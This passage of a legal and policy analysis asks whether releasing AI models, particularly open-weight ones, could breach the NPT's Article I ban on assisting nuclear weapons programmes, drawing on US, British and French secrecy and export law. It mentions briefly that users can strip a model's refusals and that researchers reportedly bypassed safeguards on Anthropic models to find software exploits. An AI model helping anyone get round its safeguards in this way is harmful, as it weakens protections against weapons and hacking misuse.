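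### Does the silence after 2006 mean anything?

No state is known to have accused the United States of breaking Article I over the archive. The report in the USAF digest describes alarmed diplomats and inspectors who called the release dangerous but did not call it illegal.

This silence is better evidence than the silence so far about AI models, because the circumstances called more clearly for a reaction. The publisher was a nuclear-weapon state, the documents dealt only with nuclear weapons, and The New York Times ran the story on its front page. A government that thought Article I covered careless publication would have had good reason to say so then.

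They also had an occasion to do so in June 2007, when the Security Council ended the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to ensure that sensitive information in the inspectors' files stayed protected, so the Council evidently thought that such papers should not circulate. But the resolution was never likely to include a finding against the United States, which had co-sponsored it.

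Several explanations for the silence have nothing to do with what the clause means. The people who complained had got what they wanted within weeks, so a legal argument would have gained them little and drawn attention to papers that were still in private hands. America's allies had no wish to embarrass it. Iran has accused Washington of violating Article I over nuclear sharing, but an accusation here would have been awkward, because Iran would have been complaining that the Americans had published something useful to a country in its situation. We can therefore infer very little from the silence about whether the other parties thought the release was lawful.

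Governments' actions are somewhat more informative than their silence. The United States sued to stop the article in 1979, helped edit the Iraqi papers in 2002 and closed the archive in 2006, and it never claimed a right to publish bomb designs to the world. Other nuclear-weapon states also took part in the editing. These actions are consistent with a belief that Article I forbids such publication, but they are equally consistent with self-interest, since no nuclear power wants more rivals. Of the three occasions, only the lawsuit produced an explicit reference to the treaty.

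The episode is better evidence of how states would react to the release of an AI model than of whether the release would breach Article I. If a nuclear-weapon state can publish weapons papers on its own website without anyone accusing it of a breach, it has little reason to expect an accusation when a private company releases a general-purpose model. That could change if investigators traced an advance in a weapons programme to a particular release, which nobody managed to do with the Iraqi papers.

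## Open-weight models: applying Article I to a file anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, as Centre for Future Generations notes, even if it finds out that a weapons programme has one. It is unlikely to find out, because it doesn't see users' questions and so can't check them for signs of weapons work. It can count downloads, but the count doesn't show whether a copy went to a university in Brazil or a weapons laboratory in Pakistan, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

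This makes the moment of publication decisive for Article I. A government may learn about the misuse of a hosted model over several months and respond, but with an open-weight model it can act only on what it knows before publication. Any breach must be in the decision to publish or in the failure to prevent publication.

### Misuse that nobody can see

In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) used the Chinese company DeepSeek as their example. Its model performed well, was cheap to train and could run on a user's own hardware, and anyone could alter its parameters. They argued that supervision had depended on the best models running only in large data centres, where their owners could look for people working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, refuse dangerous requests and check what customers used the models for. Nobody can do any of this once a comparable model runs on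 a user's own machine.

Pan and Cheng were worried about terrorists and other non-state groups. Lopez Conte (2026) shared this worry in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute. The assistance clause, however, covers only help to states. States can run a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and their physicists gain less from basic explanations than an amateur would.

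States gain more from privacy. If North Korean engineers asked a foreign hosted model for help, the provider, and perhaps an intelligence service, could learn from their questions how far they had got and where they were stuck. They can ask a downloaded model the same questions in a building with no internet connection. An open-weight model could therefore be more useful to a secret programme than the best hosted models, even if it is less capable.

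Developers can reduce the danger before publication by leaving sensitive documents out of the training data or by asking nuclear specialists to test the model. Since users can remove a model's refusals, testers learn little unless they remove the refusals first. Any such tests by DeepSeek or Moonshot would affect China's position under Article I mainly if officials in Beijing saw the results, because a private company's knowledge is not automatically the state's.

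Pan and Cheng concluded that inspections like those of the IAEA are no longer enough, partly because the agency has no mandate to monitor these models. They suggested a global tax on AI developers and users that would rise with a model's assessed contribution to the risk from weapons of mass destruction, which would give developers a reason to restrict the most dangerous models. But setting the tax would require testing every important model, and governments would learn much about what they were allowing. If Article I forbids knowing assistance, those governments would find it harder to claim they didn't know.

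### Whether weights can be Restricted Data

The United States, a nuclear-weapon state, might already have the legal power to stop a publication. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* applies the Atomic Energy Act, the law behind the Progressive case, to AI models. It distinguishes models by whether anyone can filter their answers. If a developer can, perhaps only the answers that get through are Restricted Data. If the public can retrieve nuclear information from published weights, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training put the information there.

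The difference matters because the act lets the Attorney General seek a court order against anyone who is "about to" break it. If the weights are Restricted Data, the government could go to court before the release, without waiting for the model to give a dangerous answer. Officials could also subpoena a developer to examine its model. Zhang and Henderson suspect that the law may already bar the release of some capable models, since safeguards added after training are easy to bypass.

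Their argument is strongest for a model that has memorised a weapons document, because the file then contains the document in scrambled form. It is weaker for a model that can work out an answer it never saw in training. Such a model is more like a trained physicist, whose abilities are not classified. Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. The government classified his paper but not his ability to write it. Zhang and Henderson accept that it is an open question at what point an AI system's reconstruction of a secret itself becomes secret. When they wrote, models were approaching the level of a physics undergraduate, and the leading ones are now well past it.

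They also point out that a developer that has publicly warned that its future models could help with nuclear weapons has supplied evidence that it had the "reason to believe" in harm that the Progressive case depended on. A developer that never looked into the matter would be legally safer, and a knowledge test for Article I would give governments a similar incentive not to investigate.

The act doesn't determine what Article I means, and a company in Beijing can largely ignore it. But Moonshot posted its weights on Hugging Face, which is based in New York. If a Chinese model's weights contained Restricted Data, an American company would be distributing them, and both the United States and China would have to explain why they allowed this.

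If the US government tried to stop a domestic release, it would face the free-speech question that the *Progressive* case left open. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include protections for speech either way.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the public domain

Governments agreed on how to control exports of nuclear know-how long before they had to think about AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 participating governments, including all five nuclear-weapon states. It exempted India from its inspection rule in 2008. China joined in 2004 and controls nuclear and dual-use technology through its own regulations, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010).

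Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016), governments should control the technology behind a listed item as strictly as the item itself, as far as their laws allow. Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use the item. It can be a blueprint, a manual or "technical assistance", which includes training, working knowledge and consulting. The guidelines also cover software especially designed or prepared for a listed item.

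A general AI model doesn't fit these definitions well. Moonshot did not design Kimi K3.1 Pro for enrichment plants, and it would be hard to identify the specific information in its file that such a plant requires. Yet a capable model's answers to an engineer's questions can be something like consulting. If a Chinese expert gave the same advice abroad about a listed plant, the guidelines would require China to control that advice.

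The guidelines exempt basic scientific research and any technology or software "in the public domain", meaning available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This makes sense for textbooks and journals, because no government can stop a foreign engineer from reading what is in every library, and Article IV already commits governments to exchange scientific information.

But a file that anyone may copy meets the definition as soon as it is online, so publishing it also ends the control. Taken literally, the exemption would let a company that may not send a controlled drawing to one customer post it for the whole world. Reading the exemption as covering only what was already public would avoid this result, because the first publication would still need permission. That would work for a drawing, which an official can compare with the control list, but it would do little about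 a general model, which the list doesn't cover even before publication.

The exemption also makes the most sense when readers have to do the work themselves. A paper in a library helps only someone who finds it, understands it and sees how it fits with other papers. A model can do much of this for the user and answer follow-up questions, so downloading one is in some ways more like hiring a consultant than borrowing a book. The guidelines control consulting and exempt books, but they have no separate rule for a published file that can do a consultant's job.

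Since 2004 the group has had a catch-all rule under which governments should require permission to export unlisted items if they "are or may be intended" for use in a nuclear explosive activity. Officials apply a rule like this by investigating the buyer, and a publisher has no particular buyer. Adding models to the group's list of dual-use goods would not be easy either. When governments consider a new entry, they ask whether weapons programmes have actually sought the item and whether anyone can control it, and nobody can control published weights.

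The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding. They also go further than Article III of the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment but does not mention information. Even so, all five nuclear-weapon states accept the exemption, which is fair evidence that they do not regard spreading public information as assistance under Article I. It is much weaker evidence about AI models, because the group was thinking of documents and ordinary software.

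Some evidence on the other side comes from the NPT's 2000 review conference, which called on all members to ensure that their exports of nuclear-related dual-use items to countries outside the treaty "do not assist any nuclear weapons programme". This is close to a duty to check what private companies sell abroad. But the conference addressed every member, not only the five that Article I binds, and it did not present the call as an interpretation of the article.

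New controls would also meet political resistance. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes how developing countries criticise export controls as violating their right to peaceful technology. The UN General Assembly took up the complaint in resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024, each with more support than the last. China submitted all three, although it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

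### The American order on Claude Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government went well beyond these guidelines, although its concern was hacking and the models were hosted. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain a licence before exporting its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. The order applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

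Another American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

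On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he withdrew the order entirely, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The dispute had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

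The order was legally unusual. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), House members called the order a "significant new application" of export powers.

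The order shows how quickly a nuclear-weapon state can stop access to a private company's model, but not how Washington understands Article I, because Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. Commerce also has a power that is more relevant to nuclear weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce can privately tell a company to get a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. It has used this power fairly often for chip exports to China. The United States would therefore have trouble claiming that it had no means of intervening if it knowingly allowed the release of a model that could help a bomb programme.

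The order also worked only because the models were hosted. They were already in use when officials learned about the weakness, but Anthropic could still switch them off. If the weights had been public, the same order would have changed very little.

American rules on weights have been milder. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of certain closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded weights that developers had published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026, Washington treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export, although its one general rule on weights had exempted published ones.

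### Where export controls can still work

Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Khawam (2026) is somewhat more hopeful in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published on the legal site Lawfare in September 2026. Khawam accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

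For nuclear weapons, the most promising place to intervene is probably with the developer before publication, when one company has the file and an official can still ask for a test. Sites that host downloads are less promising, because removing a file doesn't affect existing copies. Controls on the chips that run large models would not stop a government from downloading a model, but they could limit how many of its engineers can use it. These controls would restrict North Korea more than India, which has a large computing industry.

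According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some US officials talked in 2026 about restricting Chinese open models in retaliation, because they believed that Chinese developers had trained them on the output of American models. An industry campaign opposed the idea. A ban on using these models in the United States would not keep them from a weapons programme elsewhere.

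A government that introduces controls before publication also changes its own legal position, because any licence it grants for a release is the state's own act, just as an export licence for the magnets would have been. In October 2026, China proposed simplified licences for open-source AI exports. Each licence could make the state responsible for a release that would otherwise have been the company's act alone.

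### Four releases

Governments have given little guidance on who is responsible for a release. When NPT members discuss emerging technologies, they focus overwhelmingly on military uses, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*. Anyone applying the rules therefore has to work from hypothetical cases.

Suppose a developer in one of the five nuclear-weapon states publishes a capable model. Engineers in a non-nuclear-weapon state download it and finish a bomb a year sooner than they would have otherwise. Nobody in the developer's government wanted this. Whether the developer's state has breached Article I depends on who published the model and which reading of the assistance clause is correct.

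| Who published the model | If only purposeful help counts | If knowing help counts | If any actual help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private company acting alone | No breach | No breach | No breach, unless states must also prevent private help |
| A private company whose government had tested the model and found uplift | No breach | Arguable | Breach, if allowing the release counts as the state's own help |
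| A state-owned or state-directed developer | No breach | Breach, if the state directed the release and knew of the uplift | Breach, if the state directed the release |
| A government laboratory | No breach | Breach, if the state knew of the uplift | Breach |

If only purposeful help counts, none of the four governments violated Article I, because none of them wanted to help. A government could in theory publish a model to help a friendly weapons programme, but this would be an odd way to do it, since every unfriendly programme would get the same help.

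**A private company acting alone.** If Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro without instructions from Beijing, and officials knew of no nuclear danger, the company's conduct would not be attributable to the state. The state would therefore not have assisted anyone, even if the company knew the risk. The widest reading of Article I disregards what the state knew but still requires an act of the state. A critic would have to show that Article I obliges governments to prevent private help, which its drafting record makes doubtful. If there were such a duty, a government that had never asked what its leading developers' models could do would have a weak defense, because finding out would be an obvious first step.

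A government might test a company's model and find that it helps with building nuclear weapons before the company releases it. Governments do run such tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic to assess its hosted models. Testing is not assistance, and the release is still the company's act. The case against the government would be that it knew what the model could do and let the company publish it anyway.

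The argument is weaker than it was for the magnets, where the government owned the seller and the buyer was a known weapons laboratory. A government regulates a private AI company but doesn't control it. It knows that weapons programmes will have access to the model, but not that any of them has ordered it. The strength of the argument also depends heavily on what the test measured. If the test showed that the model helps amateurs understand weapons physics, the model may do nothing for a state with its own physicists. If it showed that the model solves a problem on which a known programme is stuck, the government would find it very hard to defend the release.

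The government's legal powers matter as well. If American courts would have struck down an order against publication, it is strange to say the United States assisted a foreign programme by not issuing one. The government loses this defence if it actively supported the release, for instance by funding it or formally clearing the model.

This analysis seems to favour governments that don't test, unless deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. But a government that tests has the chance to stop a dangerous release, and breaches nothing if it does.

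If a state-owned company makes its own commercial decision to publish a model's weights, the state is in much the same position as it would be with a private company. But publication is an act of the state if a ministry orders a developer to release the model, perhaps to spread the country's technology abroad.

It may still be unclear what the state knew. The ministry may have known nothing about nuclear risks while the developer's testers had found a serious one. Since the developer was following the state's instructions, there is a good case for treating its knowledge as the state's. Otherwise a government could order publication and avoid responsibility because only the company knew the risks. But the law on combining one body's knowledge with another's decision is unsettled, as it was for the Iraqi archive.

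Attribution is simplest when a government laboratory releases the model, because the laboratory is part of the state. Private contractors run several American weapons laboratories, but a contractor that publishes on the government's instructions is also acting for the state. A weapons laboratory has staff who can recognise a dangerous capability, so its government could hardly claim it didn't know about one. That claim would be more plausible if the model came from a civilian AI institute.

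The training data could make this the most serious of the four cases. A weapons laboratory can train a model on classified documents that private developers don't have, and users might then extract knowledge from the weights that isn't public. If the laboratory knew this and published the weights anyway, the release would be hard to distinguish from publishing the documents. The government could cite its promise in Article IV to exchange scientific information, but that promise is subject to Article I.

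Evidence would be a problem in all four cases. If any actual help counts, an accuser has to show that a secret programme used the model and gained from it, but the programme can run the model without leaving a trace outside its own buildings. If knowledge is the test, the accuser still has to show that the release counted as help, but the best evidence of what officials knew would be in the releasing government's files. A test report there could be evidence of both what the model can do and what the government knew.

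### If the knowledge is already public

The releasing government's simplest defence is that the model contains only public knowledge. This defence is sufficient if the model only repeats what the programme already has, and the suppliers' exemption for public-domain information suggests that governments accept it.

The defence is less convincing when the model combines scattered facts or solves a problem that no document answers. In the Progressive case, one could reply that a weapons programme's own physicists can combine the facts themselves. That reply is weaker when the model works faster than those physicists or can help in a field where the programme has no experts, because the skill to use the facts may be scarce even if they are all public.

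A government could also argue that comparable models are already available, but this doesn't excuse the release that first makes a new capability public. For later releases, the comparison should be with other models that a programme can run in private. Even a better hosted model is not an equal substitute if its provider can read the programme's questions.

### If the model is a general-purpose tool

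Most people download a model to write software or analyse documents, and nobody built it for weapons work. But Article I forbids assistance "in any way", and the magnets that went to Pakistan also had ordinary uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group likewise controls machines and materials with many civilian uses if they could make a major contribution to a weapons programme.

A general-purpose model can still fall within the clause, but its generality makes it harder to show that a government knew its release would help to build a bomb. Someone who sells magnets to a weapons laboratory knows roughly what they are for, while someone who publishes a general model knows that nearly all its uses will be harmless. A government can fairly rely on this argument if it has no specific information about the model's nuclear abilities. The argument is much weaker once specialists have reported that the model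 is unusually good at weapons work.

A critic could also ask why the developer did not leave the dangerous material out of the training data. The question is fair for documents on weapons design, which few customers need, but less so for general physics and engineering. A model trained without those subjects would be of little use for peaceful science, which Article IV requires members to share.

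### If nobody chose a state to help

A government that allows a download has not picked a recipient, but this is not a complete defence if the clause also covers help offered to every state at once, as seems likely. The lack of a chosen recipient could still be relevant to what the government knew, because officials may be unable to name a programme that will use the model.

But officials can name at least four programmes that could: those of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Article I forbids helping these states to manufacture more weapons, as well as helping other countries to build their first, so officials don't have to guess whether a weapons programme might exist somewhere. They can also be fairly confident that engineers in at least one of the four will try a free model that is good at their kind of work.

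It is much less certain that the model would help them. All four countries have already designed working weapons, and a model that could save a beginner a year might add nothing to what their laboratories know. It might help them more with the harder problem of a hydrogen bomb, or help a fifth country that is starting in secret. Before the weights are public, a government that wants to know has to ask its own weapons scientists what the model could do for each of these countries.

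## The United Kingdom and France: nuclear secrecy law and AI

Britain and France both have weapons scientists who could examine a model before its release, and at least one company in each country has published model weights. If the scientists found that a model would help a foreign weapons programme, ministers could stop the release only if a law allowed them to. Whether they have such a law affects how easily they could defend the release under Article I.

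Neither the United Kingdom nor France has a general equivalent of Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that American law treats as secret from the moment it is created. British law has narrower offences, some of which cover private work. In France, secrecy depends mostly on what officials decide to classify.

### British law on nuclear plants and enrichment

Section 11 of Britain's *Atomic Energy Act 1946* makes it a crime to pass on, without a minister's consent, information that one knows describes an existing or proposed nuclear plant, how it works or a process used in it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the information came from the government. They also do not have to prove that disclosing it did any damage, as the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, points out in *Protection of official data* (2017).

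The section lists a "model" among the things a person may not pass on, though in 1946 the word meant a physical model. The section does not mention weapons, so it fits a description of a factory that makes bomb material better than a description of a bomb. If a company commits the offence, its directors are guilty too, unless they prove that they did not consent and took proper care to prevent it.

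Parliament added two more offences after the attacks of September 2001. Section 79 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, Part 8* prohibits disclosures that might endanger the security of a British nuclear site or of nuclear material. It targets information useful to thieves and saboteurs, which a government building its own bomb seldom needs. Section 80 matters more for Article I because it lets ministers ban disclosures about uranium enrichment, which they did in 2004.

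The *Uranium Enrichment Technology (Prohibition on Disclosure) Regulations 2004* cover enrichment equipment, software made for it, and information about either that would help someone enrich uranium or make or test the equipment. They also cover designs that nobody has built, so an engineer who works out a new design at home can't freely publish it. The regulations are the closest British law comes to Restricted Data, although they cover only one technology and punish only people with a guilty state of mind.

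The government was concerned about foreign weapons programmes. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Uranium Enrichment Technology (Prohibition on Disclosure) Regulations 2004* cites earlier leaks from the Netherlands to Pakistan and from Germany to Iraq. The government was unsure whether British law could always punish such a leak, and said the new offence would help Britain "more fully to meet its international commitments".

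The memorandum does not name those commitments. If Article I was one of them, ministers evidently thought that restraining private people was relevant to meeting it. But by then Britain had belonged to the NPT for more than thirty years with this possible gap in its law. That is hard to reconcile with a strict duty to prevent private help.

In the Liberal Democrats' *Government's uranium plans will only hide the danger* (2004), Baroness Miller, a party spokesman in the House of Lords, objected that the regulations would cast a "veil of secrecy" over an industry in which the public had a legitimate interest. Ministers had partly addressed this concern by exempting information already lawfully made public anywhere in the world.

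### Ignorance and software

A person breaks the enrichment regulations by disclosing something with intent to help someone enrich uranium, or while reckless about whether the disclosure might do so. Recklessness here covers people who recognise the risk and go ahead, people who are indifferent to it, and people who never think about an obvious risk. The Law Commission criticised this definition because someone unaware of a risk is normally negligent, not reckless.

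The unusual part of the British regulations is the most important for AI developers. A legal test based on knowledge can benefit developers who avoid finding out what a model can do, but the regulations deny private companies that advantage, at least where the risk is obvious. A company could hardly call a risk obscure if other developers had publicly warned about it.

Publishing a model's weights is less clearly a prohibited disclosure. The regulations treat software and information separately, and they cover only software specifically designed or adapted for use with enrichment equipment. A general model does not meet that description. If weights are software, a company could probably publish them lawfully, but it might commit an offence by hosting the same model as a service that gave users the same information.

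A court might instead regard the weights as a record of what the model has learned, roughly as Zhang and Henderson treat some weights under American law. The weights could then contain prohibited information. A developer that had retrained its model specifically to operate enrichment equipment would have a legal problem under either interpretation.

Websites that host downloads have more protection. According to the explanatory memorandum, internet companies that pass on or store enrichment information are not liable unless they deliberately collaborate in the offence or, in some circumstances, actually know about it. A company such as Hugging Face would therefore face little risk of liability until someone told it what a file contained.

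### A British crime that resembles the assistance clause

Another part of the 2001 act is the closest British parallel to Article I, though it is not a secrecy law. Under section 47 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, Part 6*, a person commits a crime by doing anything that helps someone else develop the ability to produce or use a nuclear weapon, "knowing or having reason to believe" that it has or will have that effect. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The recipient can be anyone, and the help can take any form, including unclassified information.

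Parliament thus chose a version of the knowledge test, which shows that one of the five nuclear-weapon states thought such a test was workable for help of every kind. This only modestly supports reading Article I the same way, because a domestic statute does not determine what a treaty means, and legislators may want more proof of guilt before imprisoning a person than before holding a state responsible.

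Section 47 would be hard to apply to the publication of a general AI model, because the developer must know, or have reason to believe, that the release will help somebody. Under the enrichment regulations, a risk is enough. Most developers could truthfully say that they expected harmless uses and did not know whether any weapons programme would benefit. That answer would be much weaker if government scientists had warned them, as The Progressive's editors found in 1979.

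Ministers can also authorise acts that section 47 would otherwise forbid. An authorisation to release a model would be the state's own act, like an export licence. The need for one would be hard to explain unless ministers had considered that the release might help someone build a bomb.

### Official secrets and the 1958 agreement

The *Official Secrets Act 1989* protects information, including weapons research, that officials and government contractors hold because of their work. It does not cover what a private company discovers for itself, but a leaked secret remains protected after it reaches someone outside government. A developer that trained a model on leaked warhead documents could therefore commit an offence by releasing them through the model. The disclosure would have to be damaging, and the developer would have to know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that the documents were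 protected and that disclosing them would be damaging.

Some of Britain's most sensitive information comes from the United States. Under a defence agreement signed in July 1958, the two governments exchange classified information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. Each promises to protect what it receives, to use it for defence purposes, and not to pass it to unauthorised people or beyond its jurisdiction without the other's consent. The agreement binds the governments, and the Official Secrets Act helps Britain enforce it against individuals.

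The act does this by protecting confidential information that Britain has obtained from another state. The information stays confidential for as long as the terms on which Britain received it require. The government has to show that a disclosure was damaging, but the information's confidentiality alone can be enough to show that harm was likely.

A British weapons laboratory therefore could not publish a model trained on shared warhead data unless the United States agreed. The agreement may also limit what British officials can tell a private developer after testing its model. Saying which of the model's answers about weapons were right might disclose American secrets, much as the 1979 lawsuit confirmed Morland's article.

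The *National Security Act 2023, Part 1* goes further than the Official Secrets Act by also covering information outside government. It prohibits obtaining or disclosing "protected information", which means anything to which access is restricted, or would be expected to be, to protect Britain's safety or interests. The *National Security Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* state that the information need not be classified. The weights of a hosted model could qualify if its developer restricted access to them because the model might provide knowledge useful to a weapons programme.

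This makes the act much more useful against a spy who steals a model than against a company that publishes one. An offender must also be acting for a foreign power or intend to benefit one, and must know, or be in a position to know, that their purpose is prejudicial to Britain. A company that releases its weights to attract customers normally meets neither condition.

These offences differ in who they bind and how they treat information that is already public:

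| Offence | Covers privately produced information? | State of mind | If already public | Acts abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing nuclear plants (section 11) | Yes | Knowing that it describes a plant or process | Exempt if made public lawfully | No rule in the section |
| Disclosing official defence secrets | No | Knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that disclosure is damaging | No general exemption, but harder to show damage | British citizens and Crown servants |
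| Endangering nuclear sites (section 79) | Yes | Intention or recklessness | No exemption in the section | British nationals and companies |
| Disclosing enrichment technology | Yes | Intention or recklessness, including ignoring an obvious risk | Exempt if made public lawfully | British nationals and companies |
| Helping another to get nuclear weapons (section 47) | Yes | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that it helps | No exemption in the section | British nationals and companies |
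| Disclosing protected information for a foreign power | Yes, if access is or should be restricted | Knowing, or being in a position to know, that the purpose harms Britain | No express exemption | Anyone |

### What French officials classify

Under Article 413-9 of the French penal code, information about national defence becomes a defence secret when officials classify it. They may do so if its disclosure could harm national defence or reveal another secret. Privately produced information is protected only if officials have classified it, as can happen when a company works on a defence contract.

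Article 413-10 punishes people entrusted with a secret who disclose it, including those who do so through carelessness. Article 413-11 covers everyone else, but only if they act intentionally. Neither article exempts information that is already public, so a leak does not by itself end the protection. French courts can also try people of any nationality who commit these offences abroad, because the code counts the offences as attacks on the fundamental interests of the nation.

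A dispute over old defence papers in France showed how much depends on the classification mark. A 2008 law gave the public a right to see most defence archives after a fixed period, but historians still had to wait for officials to declassify each document, as a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, complained in a written question. Challengers argued before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, that only parliament could add such a condition. The court agreed in July 2021, and parliament then provided that classification ends automatically when a document becomes open by law.

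### Archives that never open

The 2008 law also contained a very different rule, now in Article L213-2 of the heritage code. According to the text in MSH Mondes' *Article L213-2 CP* (2020), nobody may consult public archives if this could spread information that makes it possible to design, make, use or locate nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or others of similar destructive power. The closure has no end date and applies whether or not the document was ever classified.

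A French reform that otherwise opened archives sooner made an exception for those that could help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. The government told the Assemblée nationale that these would form a new category, while papers on its deliberations and on foreign relations would become available after 25 years instead of 30.

A rule based on content, meaning what the information makes possible, has an advantage for AI because it can apply to a model's answer that no official has seen, whereas officials can classify a document only after they know it exists. The rule's test is also close to the one Article I requires, which is whether the information would help anyone make a weapon.

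But a rule based on a document's content gives people less warning than a mark on the page, and officials have good reason to apply it overcautiously. In *Amendement No 431*, a proposal to parliament, Villani, Cariou and colleagues objected that the French rule was too loosely defined and that officials interpreted it too broadly when the word "nuclear" came up. The amendment concerned papers on the health, humanitarian and environmental consequences of using nuclear weapons, which matter much more to victims than to people designing weapons. Cédric Villani, a mathematician, had earlier written the French government's report on AI strategy.

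French officials have been slow to open the records of the country's nuclear tests in Polynesia, even though the government wanted them opened. In October 2021, the government set up a commission to open them, and the first records became available thirteen months later. A later inquiry by the Assemblée nationale heard that the atomic energy commission and the defence procurement agency still seemed reluctant to open theirs. If a government applied a similar rule to AI models, its reviewers might well block harmless physics and history along with the dangerous material.

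The heritage code is much narrower. It controls access to records that public bodies have produced and gives officials no power over private authors or models. Its main effect on AI is indirect, because developers cannot train a model on records that nobody may read.

### One model in London and Paris

Suppose a private company trains a general model only on public material. Before releasing the weights, its testers find that the model can combine information from scattered papers into a sensitive account that no single paper contains. No official secrets have leaked, and the company wants only to sell its services.

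If the company is in London and the account concerns enrichment equipment, the 2004 regulations are the main obstacle. The company would argue that everything in the account was already public. Each fact was, but the conclusion drawn from them may not have been, and the regulations do not specify how to treat a new combination of public facts. According to the memorandum, once the company has produced some evidence that the information was public, the prosecution must prove that it was not.

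To do that, government experts would have to identify what was new in the account, which would confirm that it was correct. The regulations let a court exclude the public from the hearing, which would have spared the American government some embarrassment in 1979. The company could not easily deny recklessness, because its own testers had reported the risk. It would do better to argue that the weights are software and that nobody designed them for enrichment.

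If the account is about weapon design, British secrecy law gives prosecutors far fewer options. The enrichment regulations do not apply, the Official Secrets Act protects only official information, and the company is not working for a foreign power. That leaves section 47, under which prosecutors would have to show that the company had reason to believe its release would help somebody get a nuclear weapon.

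In France, the defence-secrecy offences would probably not apply to either account, because officials had not classified it. If an account happened to reproduce a classified fact, the company could say it had reached the fact independently and did not know it was secret. Officials might try to classify the account once they learned of it, but this probably would not bind a company that had never worked for them. They also could not sensibly classify the model's ability to write the account again.

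Article 411-6 of the French penal code forbids giving a foreign power, or making accessible to it, information whose use, disclosure or compilation would harm the nation's fundamental interests. It can therefore cover facts that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. Read literally, it could also apply to a worldwide model release, which makes the model accessible to every foreign power. But the offence requires intent, and applying a law on dealings with foreign powers to an ordinary commercial publication would be a stretch.

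French ministers could still act, because European export rules let them require a licence for an unlisted product by warning the exporter that it may be used for nuclear weapons. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's catch-all rule, this power works best when there is a particular buyer. If ministers did nothing, France could argue that it had only failed to extend its law to cover a private company. Britain could make the same argument about enrichment, but less easily. This difference between the two countries matters only in deciding whether a government has knowingly tolerated private help, because gaps in domestic law do not excuse a government's own assistance.

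### What the two governments have done about AI

None of the British and French provisions discussed here mentions AI, and the joint promise that Britain, France and the United States made in 2022 covers only the use of existing weapons.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. When ministers gave it that name in February 2025, they listed the development of chemical and biological weapons among the dangers it would study, along with cyberattacks and other crimes. They did not mention nuclear weapons, but they were only giving examples, so the omission does not show that the institute ignores them. Testing models seriously for nuclear weapons risks would require people cleared to see warhead information, some of which is subject to the 1958 agreement.

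The institute is part of a government department, so Britain could not treat its findings as a private matter. Ministers could let a developer publish a model's weights after the institute had reported that the model gave substantial nuclear uplift. The case against Britain would then be stronger if ministers could have used an offence such as the one on enrichment but chose not to.

France set up its own institute for AI evaluation and security in 2025. The economy ministry helps steer it with the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, which also oversees the rules on classified information. It would therefore be harder for France to argue that one office did not know what another knew than it would have been for the United States over the Iraqi archive.

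## Russia and China: state-secrets law and rules for AI

Russia and China, like France, rely mainly on officials to decide what is secret. But Russian officials can classify information that a private company owns, and in October 2026 China proposed requiring developers to get a licence before publishing the weights of very large AI models. Both governments would therefore find it harder than France would to argue that they had no legal means of stopping a dangerous release.

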